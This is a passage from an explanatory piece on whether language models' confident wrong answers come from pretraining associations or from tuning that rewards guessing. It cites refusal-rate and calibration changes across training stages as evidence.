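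The rival explanation is that tuning itself rewards confident wrong answers. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, since both predict that a tuned model will name someone when it should decline. Comparing a model before and after each stage of training helps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% after training that rewarded only correct answers, so the reward evidently contributed. However, the training might have worked partly by weakening the model's earlier tuning and bringing back an older habit of answering.

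Changes in confidence are better evidence that tuning can introduce a problem of its own. GPT-4, for example, became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning. Moon found a similar change in smaller models. Between supervised tuning and preference training, the four model families' confidence in multiple-choice answers rose by 9.3 percentage points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. A habit inherited from the base model doesn't explain why models would become more overconfident as tuning continues.

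Incentives can explain why a model answers when it should decline, but a reward for guessing does not by itself favor Columbus over any other name. Associations from pretraining can explain why the model picks Columbus. They also better explain the car-wash error, because declining was never the right response to that question and a reward for correct answers does not favor "walk" over "drive". Incentives better explain invented answers to obscure factual questions.
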